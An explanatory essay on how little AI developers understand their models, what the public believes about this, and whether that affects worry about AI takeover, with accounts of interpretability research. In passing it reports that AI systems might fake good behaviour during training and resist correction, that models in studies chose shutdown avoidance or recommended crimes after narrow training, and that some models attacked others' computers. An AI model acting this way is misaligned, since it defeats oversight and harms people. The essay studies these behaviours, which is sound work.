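# Public beliefs about whether AI developers understand their own systems, and how those beliefs affect attitudes to AI risk

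## What it means to understand an AI system

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. The companies that build these models know a great deal about how they made them, but much less about what goes on inside them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn this.

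That remark makes three claims: developers don't understand their own systems, the public thinks they do, and learning otherwise makes people more worried. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. For example, people might be surprised to learn how little developers understand but not become more worried. The worry here is that AI might permanently escape human control, which is easy to confuse with more ordinary complaints about AI. Developer understanding means how far the people who build an AI system can explain and predict what it does. It is a matter of degree, because developers understand some parts of their work almost completely and others hardly at all.

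### How a language model is made

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. Amodei gives the examples of a video game character who speaks a line of dialogue and a delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver. Both do this because somebody programmed them to, and if the tip button breaks, an engineer can find the faulty code. Ethan Zuckerman, who learned to program more than forty years ago, recalls in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) that when a program went wrong, the mistake was the programmer's, because the computer had followed its instructions exactly.

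Engineers write a language model's architecture, but not the rules it follows. The architecture specifies how the program chains together many simple mathematical operations to turn a string of words into a guess at the next word. It leaves billions, sometimes trillions, of numbers to be filled in. These numbers, called parameters or weights, set how strongly each part of the network affects the next, and their values determine whether the model produces fluent prose or gibberish.

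Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that researchers don't know how to choose good values for a model's parameters in advance, so they start with random ones. They give the model a snippet of text and have it predict the next word. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

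The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of the answers they want and reward outputs that people prefer or, in subjects like mathematics, outputs that pass a check for correctness. Finally, a company can add a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions sent to the model with every user's question.

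Even plain instructions can have unintended effects. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered most questions, including ones about the weather, with debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci attributed this to the system prompt and suspected that an engineer had made a mistake. But her evidence for what the prompt contained came from Grok, and Zuckerman points out that Grok may have made up its explanation.

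Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while training sets the network's millions of weights. They could teach the code to their students, but neither they nor anyone they knew could say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

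Neural networks may be hard to understand because human understanding, at least so far, has needed short descriptions. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and a network that plays it well reflects the complexity of the game. Much everyday knowledge is even harder to condense. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but no formula produces all of these facts. A network that learns millions of such facts may have no short description.

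Amodei's co-founder Chris Olah often says that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The researcher Sean Trott also uses the metaphor in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, though with mixed feelings. The metaphor conveys that people can create something without fully understanding it, but not which things developers fail to understand, or why.

### Four things a developer may understand

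A developer may understand the training procedure, the architecture, the computations inside the trained model, and how the system will behave in a new situation.

Developers know the training procedure because they chose the data, the goal and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they may not understand how a particular training run unfolds. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) call the lack of understanding of how weights change during training "learning opacity", and they stress that even designers with full access may suffer from it. One of the puzzles they list is "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its examples begins, much later, to handle new ones. They attribute learning opacity to three features of training: small differences in the random starting weights can grow into large ones, every adjustment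 affects the next, and the whole course depends on the data. Networks would not learn in the way they do without these features, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity will remain. Their argument is conceptual and covers only supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer.

The architecture is the easy case. Engineers wrote it, and they can state every operation in it.

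Developers know less about the computations inside the trained model. They can read every weight and record how every component responds to a prompt, which Quanta Magazine compares to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but these data don't explain the model's behaviour. People often call such a system a black box, meaning that they can see what goes in and what comes out but don't understand the workings in between. The term is slightly misleading, because developers can inspect those workings whenever they like. Interpretability, the research that tries to work out which computations produce a model's behaviour, has so far given them only a partial way to understand what they find.

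Developers learn how a system behaves in new situations mostly by testing it, but tests can fail to reveal what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Until then, the agent's behaviour could not show whether it had learned to go to the coin or to that spot. The report also finds that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave, and that pre-release tests do not reliably show how useful or risky a system will be.

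A person can know a good deal about how an AI system behaves without knowing anything about the computations that produce its behaviour. Conversely, reading a complete list of a model's weights does not help anyone predict what it will do next.

These distinctions make the dispute over whether developers "really" understand AI less contentious. When Trott submitted a manuscript on how language models process the meaning of words, a reviewer objected that the field already knows, more or less, how such models work. If that means the architecture and the training procedure, the reviewer has a point, but Trott's claim was about which weights produce which behaviour and why models pick up abilities that nobody trained them for. Psychologists have had similar trouble with the human mind. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme from the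 vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr's scheme is useful for sorting explanations of a finished model, but it leaves out how the model came to be, which is what developers know most about.

Opacity also differs from secrecy. Companies disclose little about how they build their most advanced models, and outsiders cannot look up the weights behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff presumably can, as Trott notes, even if no single employee knows everything. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy but would not make the model any less opaque.

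### One question to a chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". The question is Amodei's example.

The developer can explain from the training procedure why the chatbot answers questions at all. It learned to predict text, a lot of which mentions Texas, and post-training then taught it to reply helpfully. But the developer can't say how particular documents changed particular weights.

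The developer can use the architecture to list every multiplication that led from the question to the answer, but the list would have the same form for any other question. The same architecture would have produced nonsense with its original random weights, so the architecture does not explain why the model answered Austin and not Houston.

This question is one of the few for which researchers can explain the model's computations. Anthropic's researchers have found a circuit, a group of parts working together, that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another that leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", which matches the way a person might reason. But when Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of the millions of circuits expected to exist. Amodei says that if the user had asked for a summary of a financial document, nobody could have explained precisely why the model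 chose one word over another.

A developer who has tested many questions like this one can confidently predict that the model will answer "Austin". That confidence should fall as the situation becomes less like the tests, for example when the question sits in the middle of a long contract or is one step in a task that runs for hours. Knowing the circuit is of limited help. According to Quanta Magazine, models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary to researchers, so a rephrased question might trigger a different procedure.

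### Four beliefs about who understands and who controls

A developer-understanding belief is what a member of the public thinks about how well developers understand their systems, such as "Its developers understand it." This is the belief that matters for the claim about public surprise, but surveys tend not to separate it from three others that sound similar. "I understand AI" is about the respondent. "AI's decisions are understandable to ordinary people" is about the product, and researchers call what such items measure perceived transparency. "Its developers can control it" is about power, and people can have power over something without understanding it well.

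Trott gives the example of a person who doesn't know exactly how a toaster oven works but assumes that "someone, somewhere does". Asked whether they understand toasters, such people would say no, but that wouldn't mean they think the manufacturer doesn't understand them either.

A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others, as four imaginary people illustrate. Ana trains small networks at home and feels that she understands AI. She thinks its decisions baffle most people, and that the big companies no longer understand what their models are doing and couldn't control one. Ben has no idea how AI works and doubts that the engineers understand or control it, but when a bank's system turns down a loan and cites a low income, he thinks anyone could understand that decision. Carla finds AI incomprehensible and thinks everyone she knows does too. She is sure its makers know exactly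 how it works, but also that they can't recall it once people have downloaded copies. She is right about recall for models whose weights a company has released for download. Dev believes that nobody understands AI, including its developers, but he isn't worried because he thinks they can always switch it off.

Trust in the companies is a separate matter. Carla might also say that the engineers understand their product perfectly well and are lying about its faults.

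*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the 2023 AIMS survey, 57.2% of participants agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems", and 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". These figures add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both items, at least one in twenty agreed with both. The two beliefs can be consistent, since someone may think that humanity will be able to control AI but will fail to do so, or that people will use a perfectly obedient AI to do something terrible. The first item is about humanity's control, which is not quite the same as developers' control, and neither item is about what developers understand.

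### Takeover, the singularity and p(doom)

A takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its wishes. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales requires that the AI systems actively seize power. This excludes cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power for themselves, and cases where AI gradually makes the world too complicated for people to steer.

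Bales then describes three losses humanity might suffer in a takeover. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over what people do, take away people's ability to build decent lives, or leave humanity with no say in where civilisation goes. The most radical of these losses would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and Bales considers the argument that they will become so speculative.

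In the usual account of an AI takeover, systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Such systems may prefer a world in which they are fully in control, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts it, and a sufficiently capable one might fake good behaviour during training and wait for an opportunity to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses the term "loss of control", for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It says this would require systems to have the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the chance. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take a threat to humanity's existence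 seriously, while Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

The singularity is a hypothesised point at which AI improves so fast that humans can no longer foresee or steer events. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, popularised the word. Vinge took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then do the same. Vinge thought the event that set this off would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved".

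A survey respondent who expects a singularity soon may be looking forward to it, since a singularity need not be a catastrophe. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and expected it to be hugely positive. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, objected that a singularity requires machines to exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves, and that OpenAI's systems do neither.

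P(doom) is a person's stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or lasting disempowerment. The answer depends on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which AI researchers each answered one of three versions. The first covered extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from "future AI advances", the second added a limit of 100 years, and the third covered only such outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. The third version comes closest to describing an AI takeover. The broader wording also covers cases such as humans using AI to make a weapon that kills everyone.

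Most everyday worries about AI depend less on whether developers understand their systems. A translator can lose work to an AI system that does exactly what its developers intended, and a company can misuse personal data with a system it fully understands. In the usual takeover story, a system acts against its developers' intentions, so what they can explain and predict matters much more directly. Economists can already look for AI's effects in employment figures, and several studies have found fewer early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, whereas a takeover remains a hypothesis about systems more capable than today's. When a survey finds that most people are "concerned about AI", they may well be thinking of their wages rather than a takeover.

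## The argument that people would worry more if they knew

*Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* turns the three claims in Amodei's remark into an argument to be used in politics. Thane Ruthenis posted it on 21 December 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI.

Ruthenis thinks the public still pictures AI as the older kind, in which programmers wrote the rules. On this picture, a human deliberately built everything ChatGPT can do and understands how it works, or engineers can at least read the program and edit it with predictable results. Either way, people assume that somebody knows how it works and why it can't go catastrophically wrong. Ruthenis thinks they would be much more concerned without this reassuring assumption, and wanted campaigners for AI regulation to challenge it. A campaigner gets about five words per message to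 the public, and Ruthenis suggested "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes".

The original post gave no evidence about what the public believes. When a commenter asked what Ruthenis's view of public opinion was based on, Ruthenis edited the post to admit having no hard data and asked readers for polls. The view came from online discussions outside technology circles, conversations with people who don't follow AI, and Ruthenis's own memory of knowing little about it. Several commenters had encountered the same surprise when they told people about their work. That is some evidence, but people who chat with AI researchers are not a random sample of the public.

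Ruthenis also pointed to phrases such as "it's been programmed to", which are common in discussions of AI. These phrases are weak evidence of what people believe. One commenter suspected that many people use "programmed" loosely enough to include training. Another pointed out that developers do deliberately train chatbots to refuse certain requests, so someone who complains that a company programmed its chatbot to refuse is more right than wrong.

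### Three claims and how to test them

Researchers can check whether developers understand their models by asking the people who build and study the models, and by measuring how much of a model's behaviour those people can explain or predict.

Surveys can measure whether the public thinks developers have this understanding, provided the questions are about developers' understanding and not the respondents' own.

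Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether correcting the belief raises concern. They could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants how little developers understand, check that this changed their beliefs, and then compare the two halves' concern about a takeover. Without the check, a finding of no difference would be hard to interpret, because the message might not have changed what participants believed.

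One commenter under Ruthenis's post proposed a similar division into three questions: how well we understand AI, how well the public thinks we do, and what message would best correct the public's probable overestimate. This division leaves out whether people would worry more once they had the correct belief, which is the least obvious part of the argument.

Writers who start from much the same fact have expected different reactions. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), said the "scariest" truth about language models is that companies don't know exactly why or how the models work. MIT Technology Review's *Nobody knows how AI works* (2024) told readers that the models are glitchy, have very limited use, and probably shouldn't be trusted with credit card details. Readers who take that advice may well worry less about an AI takeover, because such an unreliable system doesn't sound able to seize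 power. The news site Mind Matters, in *Fearing the Terminator* (2025), predicted that people would worry less if they understood why programs that generate text cannot think. None of these articles measured how readers reacted.

The message was also circulating before Ruthenis recommended it. A month earlier, Hollywood, Health & Society (2023), which advises film and television writers, included a section on "The Black Box Problem" in a tip sheet. Some of the public had presumably heard that developers don't fully understand AI by the time Axios ran its article, so fewer people may need correcting now than in 2023.

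### Weather, drugs and cabbages

The most common objection to Ruthenis was that people live comfortably with many things nobody understands. A commenter called 1a3orn proposed that understanding a system means being able to replace its many interacting causes with a few labelled parts that a person can reason about. By that standard, nobody understands the weather, the immune system, anyone else's brain or the flow of gas through a jet engine, though 1a3orn was still happy to travel by plane.

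Three weeks earlier, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had made a related distinction in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, he wrote, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. But if a breeder selects cabbages that need less water and the stalks come out a weird colour, finding the reason might take decades. Byrnes put language models in the same category as the cabbages, along with drugs that work for reasons nobody has found. In the comments on Ruthenis's post, he added that it would seem misleading to tell the public that "we have no idea" how most drugs work.

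The philosopher Alex John London has used the same comparison to defend opaque AI in medicine. According to *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues against him, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works.

Ruthenis replied that people feel comfortable with a technology for several reasons. People who took AI for ordinary software should become less confident in it when they learn that it is more like drugs and cabbages, but the comparison doesn't show that AI is as safe as those are. Another commenter noted that a drug harms only people who take it, and that a new plant variety won't resist attempts to control it, whereas an AI system smarter than its makers might.

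Drugs also come with better evidence. Doctors can learn a good deal from a trial in one group of patients about how a drug will work in the next, but an AI model may do worse when its surroundings change. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be able to explain its outputs. They cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but couldn't grade many images in a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

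Blackman and Veerapen don't conclude from such cases that doctors should always insist on explanations, since careful testing can expose many of the same faults. But they find the argument against letting opaque systems make medical decisions on their own compelling. The drug comparison is therefore a weaker answer to worries about a takeover, which are about systems that act on their own.

One commenter offered a historical parallel that bears on whether people would worry, rather than whether they should. The public was wary of genetically engineered plants partly because nobody understood them in detail, and some people were reassured that humans had been altering plants through breeding for thousands of years. Byrnes answered that he had meant ordinary breeding, which has never bothered the public much. If both are right, people tolerate ignorance about a technology only when it is familiar.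 That would support Ruthenis's prediction for now, but less so as people get used to chatbots.

### Steering a model through its training

1a3orn's other objection was that developers can control a model without being able to read it. Nobody can redirect rocket exhaust after ignition, but engineers can change the rocket so that the exhaust goes where they want. Similarly, developers can choose a model's training data. 1a3orn predicted that any model that is good at chess will turn out to have had a lot of chess in its data.

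There is now good experimental evidence that what a model's training data says about AI affects how the model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, varying only what the data contained about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios in which an AI system had to choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained without added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of made-up documents about AI systems behaving well, the figure fell to 9%. On questions that the documents had not been written to match, it fell from 40% to 6%.

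But training can change behaviour that developers weren't trying to change. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers. The answers were dry, defensible and free of anything a content filter would catch. Afterwards the model had also moved to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and it sometimes gave extreme views when asked an open question about a social group. Even training on answers that the researchers wrote to be balanced moved the model somewhat to the right.

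A more dramatic case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes models that praised dictators and recommended crimes after training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The effect largely disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The paper traces the bad behaviour to a structure already in the model before this training. Blocking that structure during training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero.

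So developers can often get the behaviour they aim for, but are worse at predicting what else will change. In the insecure code case, looking inside the model helped them find a remedy. 1a3orn has argued that safety researchers should put more effort into learning how models generalise from their data, and so would probably accept much of this. Knowing how models generalise is also a kind of understanding, and developers have only some of it.

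The steering objection partly answers Ruthenis. "No idea" is an exaggeration, as other commenters also complained, and a fair message to the public would mention steering. People who heard that developers can't read a model but can usually train it to behave might worry less than people who heard only that developers can't read it. Ruthenis doubted that such qualifications would soothe anyone, since AI as chaotic as the weather and as moody as a human brain is still very unlike normal software.

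### People with no picture of software

A commenter called faul_sname thought Ruthenis credited the public with far too detailed a mental model. Another commenter said that a relative who edits photographs for a living has customers who often don't know what a file is, even when they have emailed her one before. To such people a computer is a magic box, and when it breaks they take it to "a more powerful wizard". If they have never thought of AI as a program that somebody wrote, they have no false belief to correct.

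Ruthenis replied that people with no specific beliefs about AI will apply their general beliefs about software to it, including the belief that software is written by people.

A simpler reply is that someone can assume an expert understands a machine without having any picture of how it works, as in Trott's example of the toaster oven. The customers who look for a more powerful wizard seem to make this assumption. But the objection still somewhat weakens the argument, because an assumption that people have never put into words may not be what keeps them calm. They may just not think about AI very much. A survey that asks them whether developers understand AI could also create an opinion they didn't have before.

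Other people have a definite idea of how AI works, but it differs from the one Ruthenis describes. One commenter had heard friends, some with engineering knowledge, say that ChatGPT copies its answers from a database, and had seen people claim that image generators merge pictures from the internet. Correcting these beliefs might raise concern for another reason, by making the systems seem more capable.

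And some people believe that developers understand AI because that is what they have been told. Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent advocates of halting the race to build superhuman AI, give an example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told the US Senate the same, but later conceded under questioning that it was untrue.

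### The argument from powerful black boxes

Ruthenis's argument is about what would worry people. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Katja Grace and Nathan Young, 2024) covers the separate question of whether opacity is a good reason to worry about human extinction. One of its ten arguments, "powerful black boxes", addresses this question and has four premises.

1. Humans have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
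2. Developers make today's AI systems by starting with something random and repeatedly adjusting it towards the behaviour they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms that result.
3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences than well-understood ones.
4. If such systems are powerful, the unwanted consequences may be catastrophic.

The historical premise is the easiest to attack. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024), a longer version of the argument, mentions that drug developers often rely on trial and error. Grace and Young's list adds that people have long used and improved biological products without deep understanding. Still, the argument doesn't need this premise. The premise makes AI look unusual, but an opaque system could be dangerous even if there had been many before it.

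The premise about how developers make AI is well supported. Since 2024, researchers have worked out some mechanisms, such as the circuit a model uses to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but these explain a small part of what a model does.

The comparison between opaque and well-understood systems is plausible if everything else is equal, which it rarely is. Engineers understand chainsaws completely, but a well-tested drug with an unknown mechanism is probably safer to keep at home than a chainsaw. Still, not knowing the mechanism seems to make it harder to tell when past test results will no longer apply, as with the eye-disease model in Thailand.

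The weakest premise is the step from power to catastrophe. Grace and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that the argument suggests AI is riskier than other technology but doesn't show how large the harm would be. The word "may" makes the premise hard to deny but leaves it with little content. A powerful system used by millions of people could go wrong in millions of small, unrelated ways, which would be bad but wouldn't end humanity. The failures would have to combine to produce a takeover, for example because the system is pursuing a goal and resists correction.

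Grace and Young have a separate argument for extinction, about competent AI agents with goals that conflict with human welfare. Opacity strengthens that argument, because developers who can't read a system's goals may not notice that they are bad, but opacity alone doesn't imply extinction. It may be telling that the version of the list published by AI Impacts, Grace's research group, names people who have favourably discussed eight of the ten arguments, but nobody for the one about powerful black boxes.

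Byrnes reached a similar view through a different argument. He thinks the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs is not by itself a reason for pessimism, nor is developers' complete access to its weights by itself a reason for optimism. He is far more worried about an AI takeover than the two writers he was answering, but mostly for other reasons. He expects that some people wouldn't use an easy way to control AI even if there were one.

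The public could still react as Ruthenis predicts, because people can find an argument frightening without checking its premises. One reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* wanted to know which of the ten the public and policymakers find most concerning, which only a test on those groups can settle.

### Black box, trained, grown

Ruthenis defended "black box" by comparing a model to an encrypted computation for which nobody has the key. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, the critics Byrnes was answering, call the same systems "white boxes" because developers can inspect and change every weight. Byrnes got so tired of this dispute that he asked everyone to stop using both terms. "Black box" could also mislead the public, because it sounds like a company secret and people might think that publishing the model would be enough to make it understandable. One commenter also thought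 that people for whom every computer is a black box would hear only that AI is "more black box".

Another commenter suggested a different five-word slogan, "AIs are trained, not designed". It attributes the behaviour of AIs to training and implies that developers have some control, though it is clumsy. The commenter explained that when a model misbehaves, developers can do little more than wait for it to happen again and then punish the model, as an owner might hit a dog with a rolled-up newspaper. The slogan may not frighten anyone, however, because people are generally happier around a trained dog than an untrained one.

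Yudkowsky and Soares titled one chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, they explain that modern AI violates many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. Their example of a crafted system is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant and roughly what would happen if they changed one. A commenter who had spoken about AI safety to audiences from students to politicians also preferred "we GROW AI", because it groups ChatGPT with drugs and genetic engineering rather than with PowerPoint.

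Trott thinks the metaphor of growing AI works because a gardener controls the soil and the water but not the growth itself. But people also grow familiar things like tomatoes, so a listener could conclude that AI is natural, or that growing things without understanding them has worked out well so far.

People's beliefs about how AI is made may affect what they worry about as well as how much. In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* that this is bad in different ways depending on whether its developers intended it or were aiming at something else and couldn't predict the result. Someone who believes that programmers write everything a chatbot does will blame the company's motives. If that person learns that models are grown, some of the anger at the company may turn into worry about whether it can control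 them. A survey that asks only how concerned people are about AI could miss this change.

### How far average concern could move

Even if Ruthenis is right about what the public thinks and the message works, the effect on average concern could still be small. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Say that 60% of people believe developers understand their systems, and that a campaign changes the minds of half of them. That is 30% of the public. If their concern about a takeover rises by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody else's moves, then average concern rises by

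0.60 × 0.50 × 10 = 3 points.

A message that convinced everyone who held the belief would raise average concern by 6 points. But suppose a third of those who change their minds decide, as readers of MIT Technology Review might, that AI is too unreliable to take over anything, and their concern falls by 10 points. Then concern rises by 10 points among 20% of the public and falls by 10 points among another 10%, so the average rises by just 1 point.

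An experiment that tests the argument by comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't would need to detect the 3-point difference, not the 10-point one. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. About 100 per group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. A small study could therefore find no significant difference even if Ruthenis were right about everyone whose mind the message changed.

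## What developers and researchers say they understand

Leaders of AI companies have said publicly that they don't fully understand their products. Amodei gave the fullest account, in April 2025. He said that because of this, developers can't reliably predict when a model will act in harmful ways they didn't intend. They also have to try a trick to find out whether it gets dangerous information out of a model. He added that some lenders can't use these models to assess mortgages, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

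Amodei's remark that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed rests on personal experience, and people who discuss AI with the head of an AI company are not a random sample of the public. Amodei also called developers' lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That is doubtful, since breeders and drug developers have achieved much by trial and error. A footnote to the essay lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, but its examples, which include economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain, were not engineered.

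### Public statements since 2025

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an official view. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, though the report doesn't necessarily represent those governments' opinions. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", and that researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The methods for tracing this rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

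They also compare AI with mature safety-critical industries, where engineers often have to show that a product meets a numerical standard of reliability. Computer scientists can't yet give robust figures for the chance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

By September 2026 every leading AI company had a team working out what its own models were doing, according to an Axios column. The same column quotes Sam Altman, who wrote two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman was talking about what very capable AI will do to the world, which is a separate question from how a model works. A person could understand either one without the other, as mechanics in 1900 understood car engines but could not have foreseen the car's consequences.

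Two of the best-known interpretability teams have changed their plans. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work that directly solves problems in AI safety. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but over the past year had turned to research that might help safety work within about 18 months.

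Lindsey put off the goal of full understanding largely because more urgent work came up. Anthropic's researchers now have real incidents to investigate, including cases in which its models attacked other people's computer systems. So the change of plan isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible, though neither team had achieved it before moving on.

### Tracing one answer through a model

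The simplest way to interpret a neural network would be to identify what each neuron, one of the small units that do its calculations, responds to. This partly worked in image-recognition models, where researchers found neurons for wheels and for cars. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. According to Amodei, this is because a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons and reuses neurons in many combinations. Researchers call this superposition.

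Around 2023, several groups found that sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, could separate many of these combinations into what they call features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hesitation and one for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

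Researchers can also change a feature and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic's researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a good example of a full explanation. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, with features in place of neurons, and recorded which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They found that the model used two routes at once, one from Dallas through Texas to Austin and the other directly from Dallas to Austin.

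A diagram like this could be plausible for the stand-in but wrong about the real model. To check it, the researchers replaced the real model's activity for Texas with its activity for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", California's capital, as it should if it looks up the state first.

That is a strong test, because the explanation predicted a new answer that the model would not normally give to a question about Dallas. But the researchers got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they believed they had captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody knows what share of everything a model does could be explained this way, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it.

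The earlier method also ran into trouble. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that the excitement of 2023 had faded by 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text unconnected to religion. When researchers used features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked as well or better. There are also too many features to read. Anthropic notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about things like syntax.

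### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates the numbers inside a model into English sentences. Researchers have used it to look for things that a model represents internally but doesn't write down. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26% of the problems in a common programming test, the tool's translation indicated that the model represented its situation as a test. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%.

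A translation that reads well can still be wrong, so Anthropic's researchers checked findings like this with other methods. They also asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a model that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the translation tool did better than agents without it. This shows that the tool provides some real information about the model, but finding one fault doesn't require understanding how the rest of the model works.

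Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the bolder claim in October 2026 that neural networks were never as tangled as people thought. His example was a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated neurons like this as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata thinks this one detects pointed shapes, which would explain why it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

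Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. The percentage is higher for Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent model. A neuron can respond in two opposite directions, or poles. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B are that nearly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

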